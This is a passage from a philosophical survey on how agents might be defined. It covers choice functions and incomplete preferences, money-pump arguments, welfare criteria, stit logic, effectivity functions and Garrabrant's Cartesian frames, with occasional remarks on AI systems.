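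This is a serious problem for a definition that relies on selections alone. If the definition requires α and β, it counts the rainwater as an agent and excludes the guest. If it places no conditions on selections, anything that picks from menus by a rule counts as an agent. Requiring that the selections make sense given the chooser's aims or norms would exclude the rainwater and include the guest, but the definition would then depend on aims, which it was meant to avoid. Sen's argument doesn't show that these aims must take the form of a utility function, so choosers who have preferences but no complete ranking could still count as agents.

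### Gaps in a ranking

People often have to choose before they have made up their minds. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, calls this "decisional inescapability". Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, give the example of someone deciding between bowling and a picnic. Both have their attractions, and neither seems better. The person then learns that the tram fare to the picnic has gone up by ten cents. This makes the picnic slightly worse, but many people still wouldn't prefer bowling.

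Someone who is indifferent between bowling and a picnic values them exactly equally, so the smallest change to either would settle the choice. If the picnic becomes slightly cheaper and they are still undecided, they have a *preferential gap*, which no utility function can represent. The function would have to give bowling the same number as both the cheaper and the more expensive picnic, but those two need different numbers because the person prefers the cheaper one.

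The gap shows up in the choice function. Suppose the person will accept anything on the menu unless something else there is better. Offered the expensive picnic and bowling, they would accept either. If the cheap picnic is added, they reject the expensive one but would still accept bowling. This violates β. Their choices still satisfy α, because an option that nothing on the menu beats remains unbeaten when other options are removed. They also satisfy a weaker relative of β called γ, which requires that anything the person would accept from each of two menus, they would also accept from the two combined. *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009) recounts that some preference relation explains a choice function exactly when the function satisfies both α and γ, though that relation need not be a ranking. If every finite menu is possible, the relation only has to have no cycles of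 strict preference. Choices can therefore have a definite structure even when no utility function explains them.

The third alternative is needed to see this structure, because an indifferent person and a person with a gap in their preferences may behave identically when the only options are bowling and one picnic. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, uses this point against the claim that everyone's preferences must be complete because everyone has to choose something. An arbitrary choice doesn't show indifference, and the two attitudes can be distinguished only by slightly improving one of the options.

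Bales and colleagues add that finite minds may be unable to have complete preferences, since there are infinitely many outcomes to rank and a person can perform only finitely many computations in a lifetime. Gustafsson has a good reply. A person needs only a procedure for comparing outcomes when necessary, just as a calculator can add any two numbers without storing every sum. The picnic example is harder to dismiss because the person has compared the outings and still has no preference.

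### Does a gap cost money?

The argument from coherence theorems that Shah disputed also implies that capable choosers will not have gaps for long. In Thornley's summary, the theorems supposedly show that anything that cannot be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to follow *dominated* strategies, which are worse than some alternative in at least one way the chooser cares about and better in none. The argument concludes that sufficiently advanced AI systems will avoid such strategies and so will maximise expected utility. If that is right, defining agents by their choices instead of by what they optimise would make little difference for advanced systems.

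The argument relies on a *money pump*, a series of trades that leaves someone with less money and nothing gained in return. Gustafsson presents one for a person with a preferential gap between an apple and an orange. Suppose the gap is wide enough that a few cents make no difference, and she knows in advance what the trader will offer.

1. She holds the apple, and the trader offers her the orange for it. She doesn't prefer the apple, so she may accept.
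2. The trader offers to return the apple for the orange and one cent. She doesn't prefer the orange to the apple less a cent, so she may accept again.
3. She now has the apple and one cent less than before. By refusing the first trade she would have kept the apple for free.

Bales and colleagues describe a version that repeats forever, in which the person pays for a small improvement in every cycle. They concede that incomplete preferences make people vulnerable to this. They set the problem aside but mention that sticking to plans, or taking past decisions into account, might solve it.

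Thornley proposes a rule of the second kind, under which a chooser never takes an option worse than one they have already turned down. The woman who has turned down her apple then refuses the apple less a cent and keeps the orange. She doesn't act against any preference, since she doesn't prefer the apple less a cent to the orange. Thornley argues that the rule never forces a chooser to act against a preference, provided that strict preferences are transitive and the chooser can foresee both the offers and their own later choices. The rule could do so only if every option still available were worse than something the chooser had turned down, and a chooser who foresaw that would not have turned it down.

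Thornley denies that there are any coherence theorems. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem takes completeness as one of its four conditions and doesn't involve exploitation. Dutch book arguments concern sure losses, but they restrict only a person's degrees of belief. The complete class theorem is about dominated policies and leads to expected utility, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Showing that people must have complete preferences to avoid sure losses requires extra assumptions about how they should act over a series of choices.

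Gustafsson supplies some and uses them to build a stronger money pump. The woman again starts with the apple and receives up to four offers. The trading ends if she accepts one, and she keeps the apple if she refuses all four. She decides what to do by reasoning backward from the last offer.

| Offer | What she gets if she accepts | Her reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Orange less 1 cent | She has no preference between this and the apple, so she might do either. |
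| 3 | Orange | Refusing might leave her with the orange less 1 cent and cannot bring anything she prefers to the orange, so she would accept. |
| 2 | Apple less 2 cents | Refusing leads to the orange. She has no preference, so she might do either. |
| 1 | Apple less 1 cent | Refusing might leave her with the apple less 2 cents and cannot bring anything she prefers to the apple less 1 cent, so she accepts. |

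At the first offer, she pays a cent for an apple that was already hers. In the simpler money pump she could have refused at any point, but here she has to pay because she is cautious.

Gustafsson's argument assumes that a choice should depend only on the options still available, not on what the agent gave up earlier. Thornley's rule does without this assumption, so the money pump fails. An agent who follows the rule and has refused the apple less 1 cent would never accept the apple less 2 cents, so she doesn't need to take the first offer to avoid that outcome.

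It is not obvious who is right about rationality. Ignoring sunk costs is usually good advice, but a person who knows she will ignore them has to pay a cent to protect herself from her own later choices. To define an agent, it is enough that a chooser can follow a rule that takes past options into account and keep its money. Petersen (2023) proves a general result of this kind in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. Petersen's chooser compares whole plans, discards any plan worse than another available one, and later avoids anything worse than a plan it passed up. It never accepts a sure loss or misses a sure gain, even when chance affects the outcome, and it never has to choose against its preferences.

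### The committee model

A chooser with gaps in its preferences can follow a simpler rule and trade only for something strictly better. *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) compares a system that follows this rule to a committee in which every member has a veto. If one of two members wants pepperoni on the pizza and the other wants mushrooms, they keep whichever topping they already have. Wentworth argues that such a committee can represent any preferences without cycles, with a utility function for each member but none for the committee as a whole. Wentworth gives financial markets as a real example. They are very hard to exploit, but in general they have no utility function, because trades change how wealth is distributed among the traders.

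Four years later Wentworth withdrew the claim that such a system need not follow a dominated strategy. In Wentworth and Lorell's *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), John likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy, while David likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. If they have a mushroom pizza, John vetoes a trade for anchovy. If they have anchovy, David vetoes a trade for pepperoni. So they can never go from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, although both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. They would do better to sign a contract in which each gives up one veto. They can also randomise whether each promise takes effect, with the odds set so that they get anchovy as often as before, pepperoni more often and mushroom less often. Both then gain, and if both promises take effect, the pair has a single ranking.

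If this is right, systems with gaps in their preferences have a reason to turn themselves into utility maximisers. Wentworth and Lorell offer the argument as an intuitive sketch and mention several weak points. For example, John and David must expect the same offers, and they ignore the future when they trade but not when they sign the contract. The loss also depends on the veto rule. A chooser that planned ahead as Petersen's does, and knew that pepperoni was coming, could accept the anchovy on the way to it without a contract.

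Wentworth replied to Petersen that such a chooser picks a plan at the start and then behaves as if its preferences were complete. Petersen had anticipated a similar point with the example of a mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking, its destination is predictable, but the other choice would have been just as acceptable. Petersen also proves that some choices stay arbitrary however many decisions the chooser faces, at least when its preferences are transitive and chance plays no part.

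This dispute matters for a definition based on selections because it depends on what counts as a selection. If an observer records only what the mule took, its behaviour fits a ranking with hay above water, but the gap remains if the observer records everything the mule would have accepted. The choice function contains this second kind of information, which is about dispositions and can't be learned by watching the mule walk to the hay once.

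Thornley's rule raises a further problem, because a choice function always assigns the same selection to the same menu. Offered an orange or an apple less a cent when she has given nothing up, the woman would accept either. If she has just given up an apple, she will accept only the orange, so the menu alone doesn't determine her selection. A theorist can restore the function by including her history in the descriptions of the fruit, just as one could include the rest of the plate in the descriptions of the slices, but with the same risk that any choice could then be explained. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* (2026) favours such descriptions. It argues that a utility function over whole histories can contain rules such as never being the first to break off cooperation, so an AI system can be impossible to exploit without wanting to reshape the world.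 That is a fair point about what utility maximisers may be like, but it doesn't help to define agents.

### Welfare without a ranking

Some economists have found a use for choices that fit no ranking. In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel wanted to judge which policies are good for people without assuming that those people optimise anything. They describe a choice situation by its menu and an *ancillary condition*, a circumstance that may affect the choice but should not matter to someone choosing on the person's behalf, such as which alternative is the default. They call x unambiguously better than y if the person never picks y when x is available, under any ancillary condition.

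This relation leaves many pairs unranked, but it never contains a cycle. Suppose that x were unambiguously better than y, y than z, and z than x. From the menu {x, y, z}, the person could not pick y, because x is available, or z, because y is, or x, because z is. But they must pick something, so such a cycle is impossible. Any advice based on the relation is therefore consistent, however erratic the person's choices are. If someone chooses between tea and coffee depending on which is listed first, the relation does not rank the two drinks. But if they never take a stale biscuit when a fresh one is available, it ranks the fresh biscuit as better for them.

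The polite guest is a harder case. The choices in the table make both the small and the medium slice unambiguously better than the large one, even though the guest would enjoy the large one most. If the economist also considers evenings when the guest eats alone, and treats company as an ancillary condition, the large slice is no longer unambiguously worse than either of the others. Bernheim and Rangel let the economist set aside some choices, such as those made by someone who misunderstood the options, but the guest understood them. The economist has to consider the guest's values to decide whether company is an ancillary condition or part of what the guest is choosing, as Sen would expect.

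Robert Sugden, in *The Opportunity Criterion* (2004), avoids this question by giving up on ranking outcomes for people. His standard is how much opportunity people have to get whatever they may turn out to want, whether or not their wants are consistent. He proves that competitive markets do well by this standard even if consumers' preferences are incoherent. Economists had previously derived this result from coherent preferences. Because the standard depends on people's options rather than their selections, the trader's offers count as added opportunities for the woman with the apple, even if she loses a cent by accepting them.

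Both approaches start with a person and a list of things that person could have. Choice functions do too, because a menu is always a menu for someone. In the gas grill model, a theorist could treat the four knob positions as the cook's menu, or the four flame heights as the gas's menu, and check either set of choices against α and β. Neither condition would show whether it was the cook or the gas that had alternatives.

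## Can an agent be defined by the futures it can choose between?

A menu doesn't show what the cook or the gas could bring about. *Stit theory*, the logic of "seeing to it that", starts from options instead of selections. It models the future as open and each option as a set of possible futures. By taking an option, an agent rules out the futures outside that set.

Belnap (1991), in *Backwards and Forwards in the Modal Logic of Agency*, traces the general idea to Anselm of Canterbury, who around 1100 analysed doing as making something the case or not the case. In 1969 Brian Chellas gave "sees to it that" its first exact semantics, in which an individual sees to whatever is true in all the worlds under their control. Chellas did not explain what this control was, but Nuel Belnap, Michael Perloff, Ming Xu and John Horty explained it using a tree of possible futures.

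### Options as bundles of histories

Each point of the tree is a *moment*, a state of the whole world at an instant. The tree can branch only towards the future, because the past is settled. A *history* is one complete path through the tree, from the beginning of time to the end. Many histories may pass through a moment $m$, and $H_m$ is the set of them.

Xu's *Combinations of Stit and Actions* sets out the standard definition, which adds a non-empty set called Agent and a function called Choice to the tree. For each agent α and moment m, Choice divides $H_m$ into non-overlapping groups, which are α's options at m. If α takes an option, the actual history will be one of those in the group, but α has no control over which. (An economist's choice function gives the options an agent picks, whereas Choice gives the options open to it.) An agent may have only one option, containing every history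 in $H_m$. Belnap suggests that most of us may be in this position most of the time, and certainly when asleep.

Choice must satisfy two constraints. Under the first, *no choice between undivided histories*, two histories that still share a moment later than m belong to the same option at m. For example, if someone will decide tomorrow between tea and coffee, the tea and coffee histories share every moment until then, so nobody can choose between them today.

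The second is *independence of agents*. Pick one option for each agent, in any combination, and write f(α) for the option picked for α. At least one history must belong to all of them:

$$\bigcap_{\alpha \in \text{Agent}} f(\alpha) \neq \emptyset$$

Xu illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors. Whichever sign one player throws, the other can throw any of the three, so all nine combinations must be possible.

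### Who sees to what

A sentence about an open future, such as "the grill will light", may be true on one history through m and false on another. Stit theorists therefore evaluate sentences at a moment and a history together, written m/h. Let $\text{Choice}^m_\alpha(h)$ be the option of α's that contains h. There are two main readings of "α sees to it that A". The *Chellas stit* requires α's choice to guarantee A:

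$$m/h \models [\alpha]_c A \iff m/h' \models A \text{ for all } h' \in \text{Choice}^m_\alpha(h)$$

The *deliberative stit* also requires that A was not already certain:

$$m/h \models [\alpha]_d A \iff m/h \models [\alpha]_c A \text{ and } m/h'' \not\models A \text{ for some } h'' \in H_m$$

Suppose that Ann has her hand on the valve of a gas grill and Ben has his finger on the igniter. At the same moment, Ann either opens the valve or leaves it closed, and Ben either presses the igniter or doesn't. The grill lights only if the valve is open and Ben presses. There are four histories:

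| History | Ann | Ben | Does the grill light? | Who sees to it that this happens? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | Opens the valve | Presses | Yes | Neither alone |
| h₂ | Opens the valve | Doesn't press | No | Ben |
| h₃ | Leaves it closed | Presses | No | Ann |
| h₄ | Leaves it closed | Doesn't press | No | Ann and Ben, each separately |

Ann's options are {h₁, h₂} and {h₃, h₄}, and Ben's are {h₁, h₃} and {h₂, h₄}. Each of Ann's options shares one history with each of Ben's, so their choices are independent. On h₃, Ann has taken {h₃, h₄}. The grill stays unlit on both histories and would have lit on h₁, so Ann sees to it that the grill stays unlit. Ben has taken {h₁, h₃}, which leaves open whether the grill lights. On h₁, neither of them guarantees a flame alone, but they do together, because h₁ is the only history their two options share.

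If there is already meat on the grill, it is there on all four histories. The Chellas stit then implies that Ann and Ben both see to it that the meat is there, while the deliberative stit implies, more naturally, that neither does.

The deliberative stit also gives an analysis of refraining, as seeing to it that one doesn't see to something. By keeping the valve closed, Ann could see to it that the grill stays unlit, whatever Ben does. If she opens the valve, she sees to it that she doesn't do this, so she refrains from preventing a flame. Müller (2014), in *Nuel Belnap on Indeterminism and Free Action*, points out that someone who refrains in this sense need not be able to guarantee the opposite result. Ann, for example, can't ensure that the grill lights.

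Belnap and Perloff's original operator, the *achievement stit*, is about the present results of past choices. Ann has seen to it that the grill is unlit now if one of her earlier choices guaranteed this and it was not certain before she chose.

None of these definitions uses a belief, a preference or a utility. The model contains only a tree, a set of agents, their options, and the facts at each moment and history. The table would be the same if Ann hated barbecues or had no idea what the valve does. Belnap leaves out intention on purpose. The theory also doesn't require choices to be consistent with each other, so it applies to the polite guest and the person with a gap in her preferences.

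### What an agent can force

Game theorists have a related way to describe agents without mentioning what they want. Hervé Moulin and Bezalel Peleg introduced the *effectivity function*, which gives, for each group of players, the sets of outcomes that the group can force. A group can force a set if its members can act so that the outcome falls in the set whatever everyone else does. Ann and Ben can each force the grill to stay unlit, but it takes both of them to force it to light. If two groups have no members in common, and one can force a set X while the other can force a set Y, together they can force the overlap of X and Y. So two such groups can never force incompatible results.

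Marc Pauly's *coalition logic* has a formula meaning that a group can ensure A, whereas a stit sentence describes what an agent does on a particular history. Stit theory can also express ability, by saying that the agent sees to A on at least one history passing through the moment.

Effectivity functions describe only what an agent can force, so they leave out some options. Suppose a machine has one button that gives tea and another that gives tea or coffee at random. A customer who can force the outcome to be tea can thereby force it to be "tea or coffee". Removing the second button therefore doesn't change what the customer can force, although it removes any chance of coffee. In a stit model, the second button is a separate option.

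*Concurrent Game Structures for Temporal STIT Logic* (Boudou and Lorini, 2018) connects stit theory more closely with computer science by using structures common in AI research, which list the possible next states for every combination of simultaneous actions. If time comes in steps, a sentence of the paper's temporal stit logic is true in some stit tree exactly when it is true in one of these structures. Both kinds of model start with a fixed set of agents numbered 1 to n.

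### Who belongs in the set

Stit theory doesn't explain what makes something a member of Agent. We can put a radioactive atom in the set and give it two options, one containing the histories on which it decays in the next minute and the other containing the rest. If it decays and a Geiger counter clicks as a result, the atom has seen to it that the counter clicks. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of *Facing the Future*, the book in which Belnap, Perloff and Xu set out their theory, notes that nothing in the theory forbids counting truly random processes as agents. Belnap himself decides which forks in his tree diagrams are choices for an agent and which are possibilities for "Nature".

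The independence constraint excludes some sets of agents. Two agents can't have the same pair of options, because independence would require a history in which one takes the first option and the other takes the second, and no history belongs to both options. Xu proves a similar result for actions, that only one agent can perform a given free action, meaning one that might not have happened. So if the positions of a grill's knob are the cook's options, they can't also be the knob's. But the theory equally allows them to be the knob's options and the cook to have none.

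The constraint also allows agents that correspond to nothing we would recognise. In the grill example, we could replace Ben with Carol, whose options are {h₁, h₄} and {h₂, h₃}. Carol decides whether the valve and the igniter "match", meaning that both get used or neither does. Each of her options shares exactly one history with each of Ann's, so Ann and Carol are as independent as Ann and Ben were. The tree contains nothing that distinguishes Ben, a real agent, from Carol, an invented one.

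Stit theorists mostly reply that they never set out to define agents. Belnap, Perloff and Xu describe their subject as the causal structure of agency, and a reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews accepts that the objection about random processes doesn't count against this aim. Others add what is missing, and Müller's volume includes versions of the theory with utilities, subjective probabilities, and attitudes such as beliefs and desires. In *Action theories* (2018), Herzig, Lorini and Troquard survey extensions with knowledge, belief and obligation.

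The philosopher Robert Kane, another contributor to Müller's volume, argues that open branches are necessary for free will but not sufficient. An agent must also be able to take more than one of them voluntarily, intentionally and rationally, not merely by accident. This requirement would exclude the atom. Kane also describes a more basic kind of action, in which an agent guides its behaviour towards a goal and adjusts both the goal and the plan in response to feedback. This kind of action may not need open branches. It is a plausible account of what the atom lacks, but it relies on goals, which stit theory does not use.

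### Models that change the answer

Even when everyone agrees on who the agents are, what those agents see to can depend on how the theorist models the situation. The computer scientist Marek Sergot shows this with several examples in the volume Müller edited.

Some of them concern independence, the constraint that every combination of different agents' choices must be possible. Two people in a room may each be able to leave through a narrow doorway, but not both at once, so their options are not independent. Belnap calls the constraint "Something Happens", but Sergot objects that some combination of actions always happens even without it. Requiring every combination to be possible is much stronger. Müller defends the constraint on the grounds that people who act at the same time in different places can't affect each other's choices. The tree contains no places, so stit theorists have to add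 independence as an axiom. Müller's reason is a good one when agents are far apart, but not when they are trying to use the same door.

Describing the doorway in more detail can restore independence. Suppose each person can try to leave or not, and if both try, either the stronger one gets through or both fail. Any combination of attempts is now possible, but the added detail also changes who sees to what. If the stronger person leaves, the simpler model implies that both people see to it that the weaker one stays, while the detailed model implies that only the stronger one does if both tried to leave. Sergot finds it disturbing that the answer depends on the level of detail, especially since there may be no most detailed model to settle the matter.

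Independence also implies that no agent can see to it that another agent sees to something, at least in the deliberative sense. Suppose Ann sees to it that Ben sees to it that A. Each of Ben's options shares a history with the option Ann has taken, and on that history Ben's option guarantees A. All of Ben's options therefore guarantee A, so A was certain from the start and nobody saw to it. If Ann gives Ben an order that he is bound to obey, then under the theory, either Ben does not see to the result or the two are not independent.

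This matters for systems that follow a fixed rule. In another of Sergot's examples, two cyclists approach each other on a path, and they crash unless both swerve left or both swerve right. The second cyclist always swerves left by reflex. If the model contains only what this cyclist will actually do, there are two histories, and the first cyclist alone sees to it that they crash or that they don't. If the model also includes histories on which the second cyclist swerves right, there are four, and neither cyclist sees to the result alone. Sergot knows of no general principle for choosing between these models. The same problem arises for a trained Go program whose policy no longer changes. The program may have just one option at each turn if the tree contains only the moves its policy prescribes, but it has many if the tree contains every legal move.

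The requirement of a guarantee causes trouble as well. If someone tilts a table and a vase falls off and breaks, we would say that they broke it. But the vase might have stayed on the table or survived the fall, so they didn't see to it that it broke. Sergot considers two weaker requirements:

- The vase broke, and it *would not* have broken if the person had acted differently. This is still too strict, because the person might have broken it in another way, such as by jolting the table.
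- The vase broke, and it *might not* have broken if the person had acted differently. This is too lax. If someone carries a vase outside and it starts to rain, it might not have rained if they had stayed indoors, but they are not responsible for the rain.

Most harms for which people hold each other responsible are like the broken vase, in that nobody's choice made them certain.

Recent work on obligations and AI takes the set of agents for granted. *The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (2026) drops the tree and divides the possible worlds at each moment into choices "for every agent in the language", so the agents are whatever the language has names for. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) uses a stit operator to express the European Union's AI law in a form a computer can reason about, with agents as one of the basic types. *Deontically Constrained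 Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) translates the decision problems of systems that learn from rewards into stit models, to check whether the systems meet their obligations. It too starts from a fixed set of agent names, and it gives each history a value. An action is optimal in the stit model exactly when it comes from one that maximises expected reward in the original problem, so the model relies on utility as well as on named agents. Such logics can help work out whether an AI system or its operator brought about some harm, but only after someone has decided which of them are agents.

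## Can a world model be divided into an agent's options and an environment?

Stit theory starts from a list of agents and gives each of them options. In 2020, Scott Garrabrant at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, developed *Cartesian frames*, which start from a set of possible worlds instead. The theorist divides what determines which world comes about into a part that an agent chooses and a part that belongs to its environment. There are many ways to make this division for the same set of worlds. Rohin Shah gives the example of a sports team in a newsletter summary of the theory. The team can be the agent, with the other team and the playing field as its environment, or a single player can be the agent, with the teammates in the environment too.

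Within each frame, the agent is separate from its environment, as Alexei is separate from the video game he plays. But this separation is only a way of looking at the worlds, which also contain the agent.

### Rows, columns and worlds

Let W be a set of possible worlds. A Cartesian frame over W has three components:

$$C = (A, E, \cdot), \qquad \cdot : A \times E \to W$$

A is the set of the agent's options, E is the set of ways the environment can be, and a · e is the world that results from option a in environment e. If A and E are finite, one can write the frame as a matrix with a row for each option, a column for each environment and a world in each cell. Mathematicians had already studied such matrices as Chu spaces. The walker's umbrella problem can be laid out the same way, but its cells contain utilities, while a frame normally doesn't indicate which worlds the agent would like.

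Garrabrant and colleagues call the elements of A acts. In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant (2020) avoids the words "actions" and "outputs" and describes them as possible ways the agent can choose to be. The difference matters when an agent can react to something. A walker who takes an umbrella only when it rains has chosen one element of A, although what she does varies with the weather. With this wording, the theorist also doesn't have to decide whether a speaker's output is the movement of the mouth or the words. The theory is about which facts about the world an agent can make true, however it does so.

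Garrabrant and colleagues take as their most fundamental building block the idea that "an agent can freely choose from a set of available actions". They leave probability and utility for later work. A frame therefore describes what an agent could do, but not what it will or ought to do.

### Control and observation

An *event* is a set S of worlds, such as all the worlds in which the walker has an umbrella. An agent can *ensure* S if at least one row lies entirely inside S, and can *prevent* S if at least one row lies entirely outside it. If the agent can do both, it *controls* S:

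$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Ensure}(C) &= \{S \subseteq W : \exists a \in A\ \forall e \in E,\ a \cdot e \in S\} \\
\text{Prevent}(C) &= \{S \subseteq W : \exists a \in A\ \forall e \in E,\ a \cdot e \notin S\} \\
\text{Ctrl}(C) &= \text{Ensure}(C) \cap \text{Prevent}(C)
\end{aligned}$$

Frames have no sensors, so Garrabrant defines observation through choice as well. An agent *observes* S if it can make its behaviour depend on S in every possible way. For any two options a₀ and a₁, it must also have an option a that amounts to "if S, do a₀; otherwise do a₁":

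$$a \cdot e = \begin{cases} a_0 \cdot e & \text{if } a \cdot e \in S \\ a_1 \cdot e & \text{if } a \cdot e \notin S \end{cases} \qquad \text{for every } e \in E$$

If even one of these conditional options is missing, the agent does not observe S.

Garrabrant illustrates the definitions with three versions of the umbrella problem. In the first, the walker has to choose without knowing the weather. She carries an umbrella (u) or doesn't (n), and there is rain (r) or sun (s):

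$$\begin{array}{c|cc}
 & r & s \\ \hline
u & ur & us \\
n & nr & ns
\end{array}$$

The first row lies inside {ur, us} and the second lies outside it, so she controls whether she has an umbrella. She doesn't observe the weather, because no row contains both ur and ns, the worlds that would result from carrying an umbrella only in the rain. She observes only the trivial events, the set of all worlds and the empty set.

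In the second version, she sees the weather before she chooses. This gives her two more options, carrying the umbrella only if it rains (u↔r) and only if it is sunny (u↔s):

$$\begin{array}{c|cc}
 & r & s \\ \hline
u & ur & us \\
n & nr & ns \\
u \leftrightarrow r & ur & ns \\
u \leftrightarrow s & nr & us
\end{array}$$

She now observes whether it rains. She controls whether she has an umbrella, and also whether having one matches the weather. The matrix doesn't determine which of her four options are basic. We could treat u and n as basic and the other two as combinations of them, or we could treat matching and mismatching the weather as basic. In the second case, always carrying an umbrella is the combination "match if it rains, mismatch if it is sunny".

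In the third version, a meteor may strike the earth before she is born. There is then no question of an umbrella, so the result is the same world m in every row:

$$\begin{array}{c|ccc}
 & r & s & m \\ \hline
u & ur & us & m \\
n & nr & ns & m \\
u \leftrightarrow r & ur & ns & m \\
u \leftrightarrow s & nr & us & m
\end{array}$$

She now controls nothing. Every row contains m, so she can't prevent an event that includes m or ensure one that doesn't. She can still ensure the event {ur, us, m}, which means that she carries an umbrella if there is no meteor. Strangely, she also observes whether the meteor strikes, although she doesn't exist if it does. All her options have the same result when it strikes, so she trivially has every conditional option that the definition requires.

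A definition that required agents to control something would therefore exclude almost everyone, because almost anyone might never have been born. Garrabrant mentions two ways to avoid this. One is to assume that there is no meteor, which deletes the third column, so the walker again controls everything she did before. The other is to focus on what an agent can ensure instead of what it controls.

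### Why an agent cannot observe what it controls

Suppose an agent controls S, and there is at least one way, e, that the environment can be. Then some option a₁ always leads to a world in S, and some option a₀ always leads to a world outside it. If the agent also observed S, it would have an option a that amounts to "if S, do a₀; otherwise do a₁". If the world a · e is in S, it must equal a₀ · e, which is outside S. If it is outside S, it must equal a₁ · e, which is in S. Both cases are contradictory, so the agent cannot have option a and therefore does not observe S. For example, if the walker could observe whether she was going to carry an umbrella, she could decide to leave it at home exactly when she carries it.

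The same reasoning shows that if an agent observes an event, every column must lie entirely inside the event or entirely outside it, so the environment alone must determine whether the event happens. This condition isn't sufficient for observation. In the first version of the umbrella problem, the environment determines whether it rains, but the walker lacks the options she would need to respond.

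An agent with only one option observes everything, since "if S, do a; otherwise do a" is just a. The rock that blocks the pipe, if we give it a single row, observes whether the water is flowing, who is president and everything else. An agent that could pick the world itself would have a matrix with a single column. It would control every event that is neither certain nor impossible, and observe only the trivial ones. Garrabrant admits that it seems odd to say a powerless bystander observes everything. The justification is that in a theory about choices, the closest thing to an input is something an agent can make its choices depend on. This is reasonable, but it means that observing a lot is not evidence of agency.

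The theorem suggests that the facts an agent observes must come before the facts it controls, although frames don't represent time. Shah gives the example of a chess game in which Alice plays White and Bob plays Black. If Alice's options are strategies for the whole game, she doesn't observe Bob's first move, because her own first move can't depend on it. But if we treat her first move as part of the environment and consider only her remaining choices, she does observe Bob's first move in the new frame. Repeating this for each of her moves gives a series of frames in which Alice controls less and less and observes more and more.

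### Coarse and detailed worlds

A possible world may be a complete history of every particle, or a rough description such as "Amy has a sandwich for lunch", which doesn't specify the colour of her socks. If a function p maps each detailed world to a coarser one, we can make a frame less detailed by replacing each entry a · e with p(a · e).

Garrabrant and colleagues describe an agent who can ask for chocolate or not. There may be only oranges (O), only apples (A), or one of these fruits and chocolate (OC and AC). The agent ends up with an orange (o), an apple (a) or chocolate (c):

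$$\begin{array}{c|cccc}
 & O & A & OC & AC \\ \hline
\text{Ask} & o & a & c & c \\
\text{Don't ask} & o & a & o & a
\end{array}$$

Suppose we now record only how much the agent enjoys the snack, with 2 for either fruit and 3 for chocolate. The rows become 2, 2, 3, 3 and 2, 2, 2, 2. The first two columns are now the same, and so are the last two. The theory treats frames that differ only in duplicate rows or columns as equivalent, so two columns are enough. The numbers here are utilities, so the theory can include utility as one more coarse description of the worlds, but it doesn't use utility to define the snacker as an agent.

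Changing the level of detail can change what an agent observes. *Functors and Coarse Worlds*, another of Garrabrant's 2020 posts, gives the example of an AI system that receives a number and has to answer whether it is prime. Working this out uses a lot of energy and makes the machine hot. It has six options:

| Option | If the number is prime | If it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Work it out and answer correctly | Right, hot | Right, hot |
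| Work it out and answer wrongly | Wrong, hot | Wrong, hot |
| Answer "prime" without thinking | Right, cool | Wrong, cool |
| Answer "not prime" without thinking | Wrong, cool | Right, cool |
| Waste energy and answer "prime" | Right, hot | Wrong, hot |
| Waste energy and answer "not prime" | Wrong, hot | Right, hot |

If we ignore the heat, the system observes whether the number is prime, because it has every combination of right and wrong answers. It no longer observes this when the worlds include the heat. To do so, it would need an option that gives the cool answer "prime" for primes and the cool answer "not prime" for other numbers, but no row of the table is right and cool in both columns.

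Control is more stable across levels of detail. If an event can be expressed at both levels, an agent that controls it at one also controls it at the other.

### Putting agents together

The theory also has ways of combining agents. The *sum* of two frames represents an agent that can choose any option available to either original agent. Its rows are the rows of both frames, and each of its columns pairs a column from one frame with a column from the other, because the environment must determine an outcome whichever frame the agent's option comes from.

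The *tensor* represents two agents who work together as a team. If their options are A and B, the team's options are all the pairs in A × B. The team's environments are harder to define, because each agent was part of the other's environment. If the two frames are (A, E, ·) and (B, F, ⋆), *Cartesian Frames Definitions* gives the team one environment for every pair of functions g: A → F and h: B → E that satisfy

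$$b \star g(a) = a \cdot h(b) \qquad \text{for all } a \in A,\ b \in B$$

The function g specifies which environment the second agent faces when the first takes option a, and h does the same in the other direction. The condition requires the resulting world to be the same from both points of view.

The tensor can have more environments than one would expect. Suppose Ann controls the valve of a gas grill, Ben controls the igniter, and the worlds record only whether the grill lights. Two pairs of functions satisfy the condition, and each gives an environment. In one, the grill lights if Ann opens the valve and Ben presses the igniter. In the other, it never lights, whatever they do. The tensor therefore represents a team that can't ensure that the grill lights, although Ann and Ben together can.

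The two separate frames don't contain enough information to rule out the empty bottle. In a similar case that Shah describes, two people can each press a button, and their frames leave open whether a third person could press it too. If the worlds also include what each person did, the extra environment disappears. *Sub-Sums and Sub-Tensors* (2020) defines versions of both operations that can remove such spurious environments.

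### Does the rain choose?

Swapping the rows and columns of any frame produces another frame, in which the old environment is the agent. In the meteor frame, the swap gives the environment three options: rain, sun or a meteor. It controls 14 of the 32 possible events, while the walker controls none. So if we identified agents by how much they control, the environment would be a better example of an agent than the walker.

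This symmetry is deliberate, and much of the mathematics depends on it. A theorist can still interpret the rows as what the agent could do and the columns as what might be the case for all the agent knows. Garrabrant suggests that the environment can represent the agent's uncertainty. But the theorist has to decide beforehand which side is choosing and which is uncertain, because nothing in the matrix shows this. Jeffrey's definition of an act as something one can make true "if he pleases" would exclude the rain, but a frame doesn't represent what anyone pleases.

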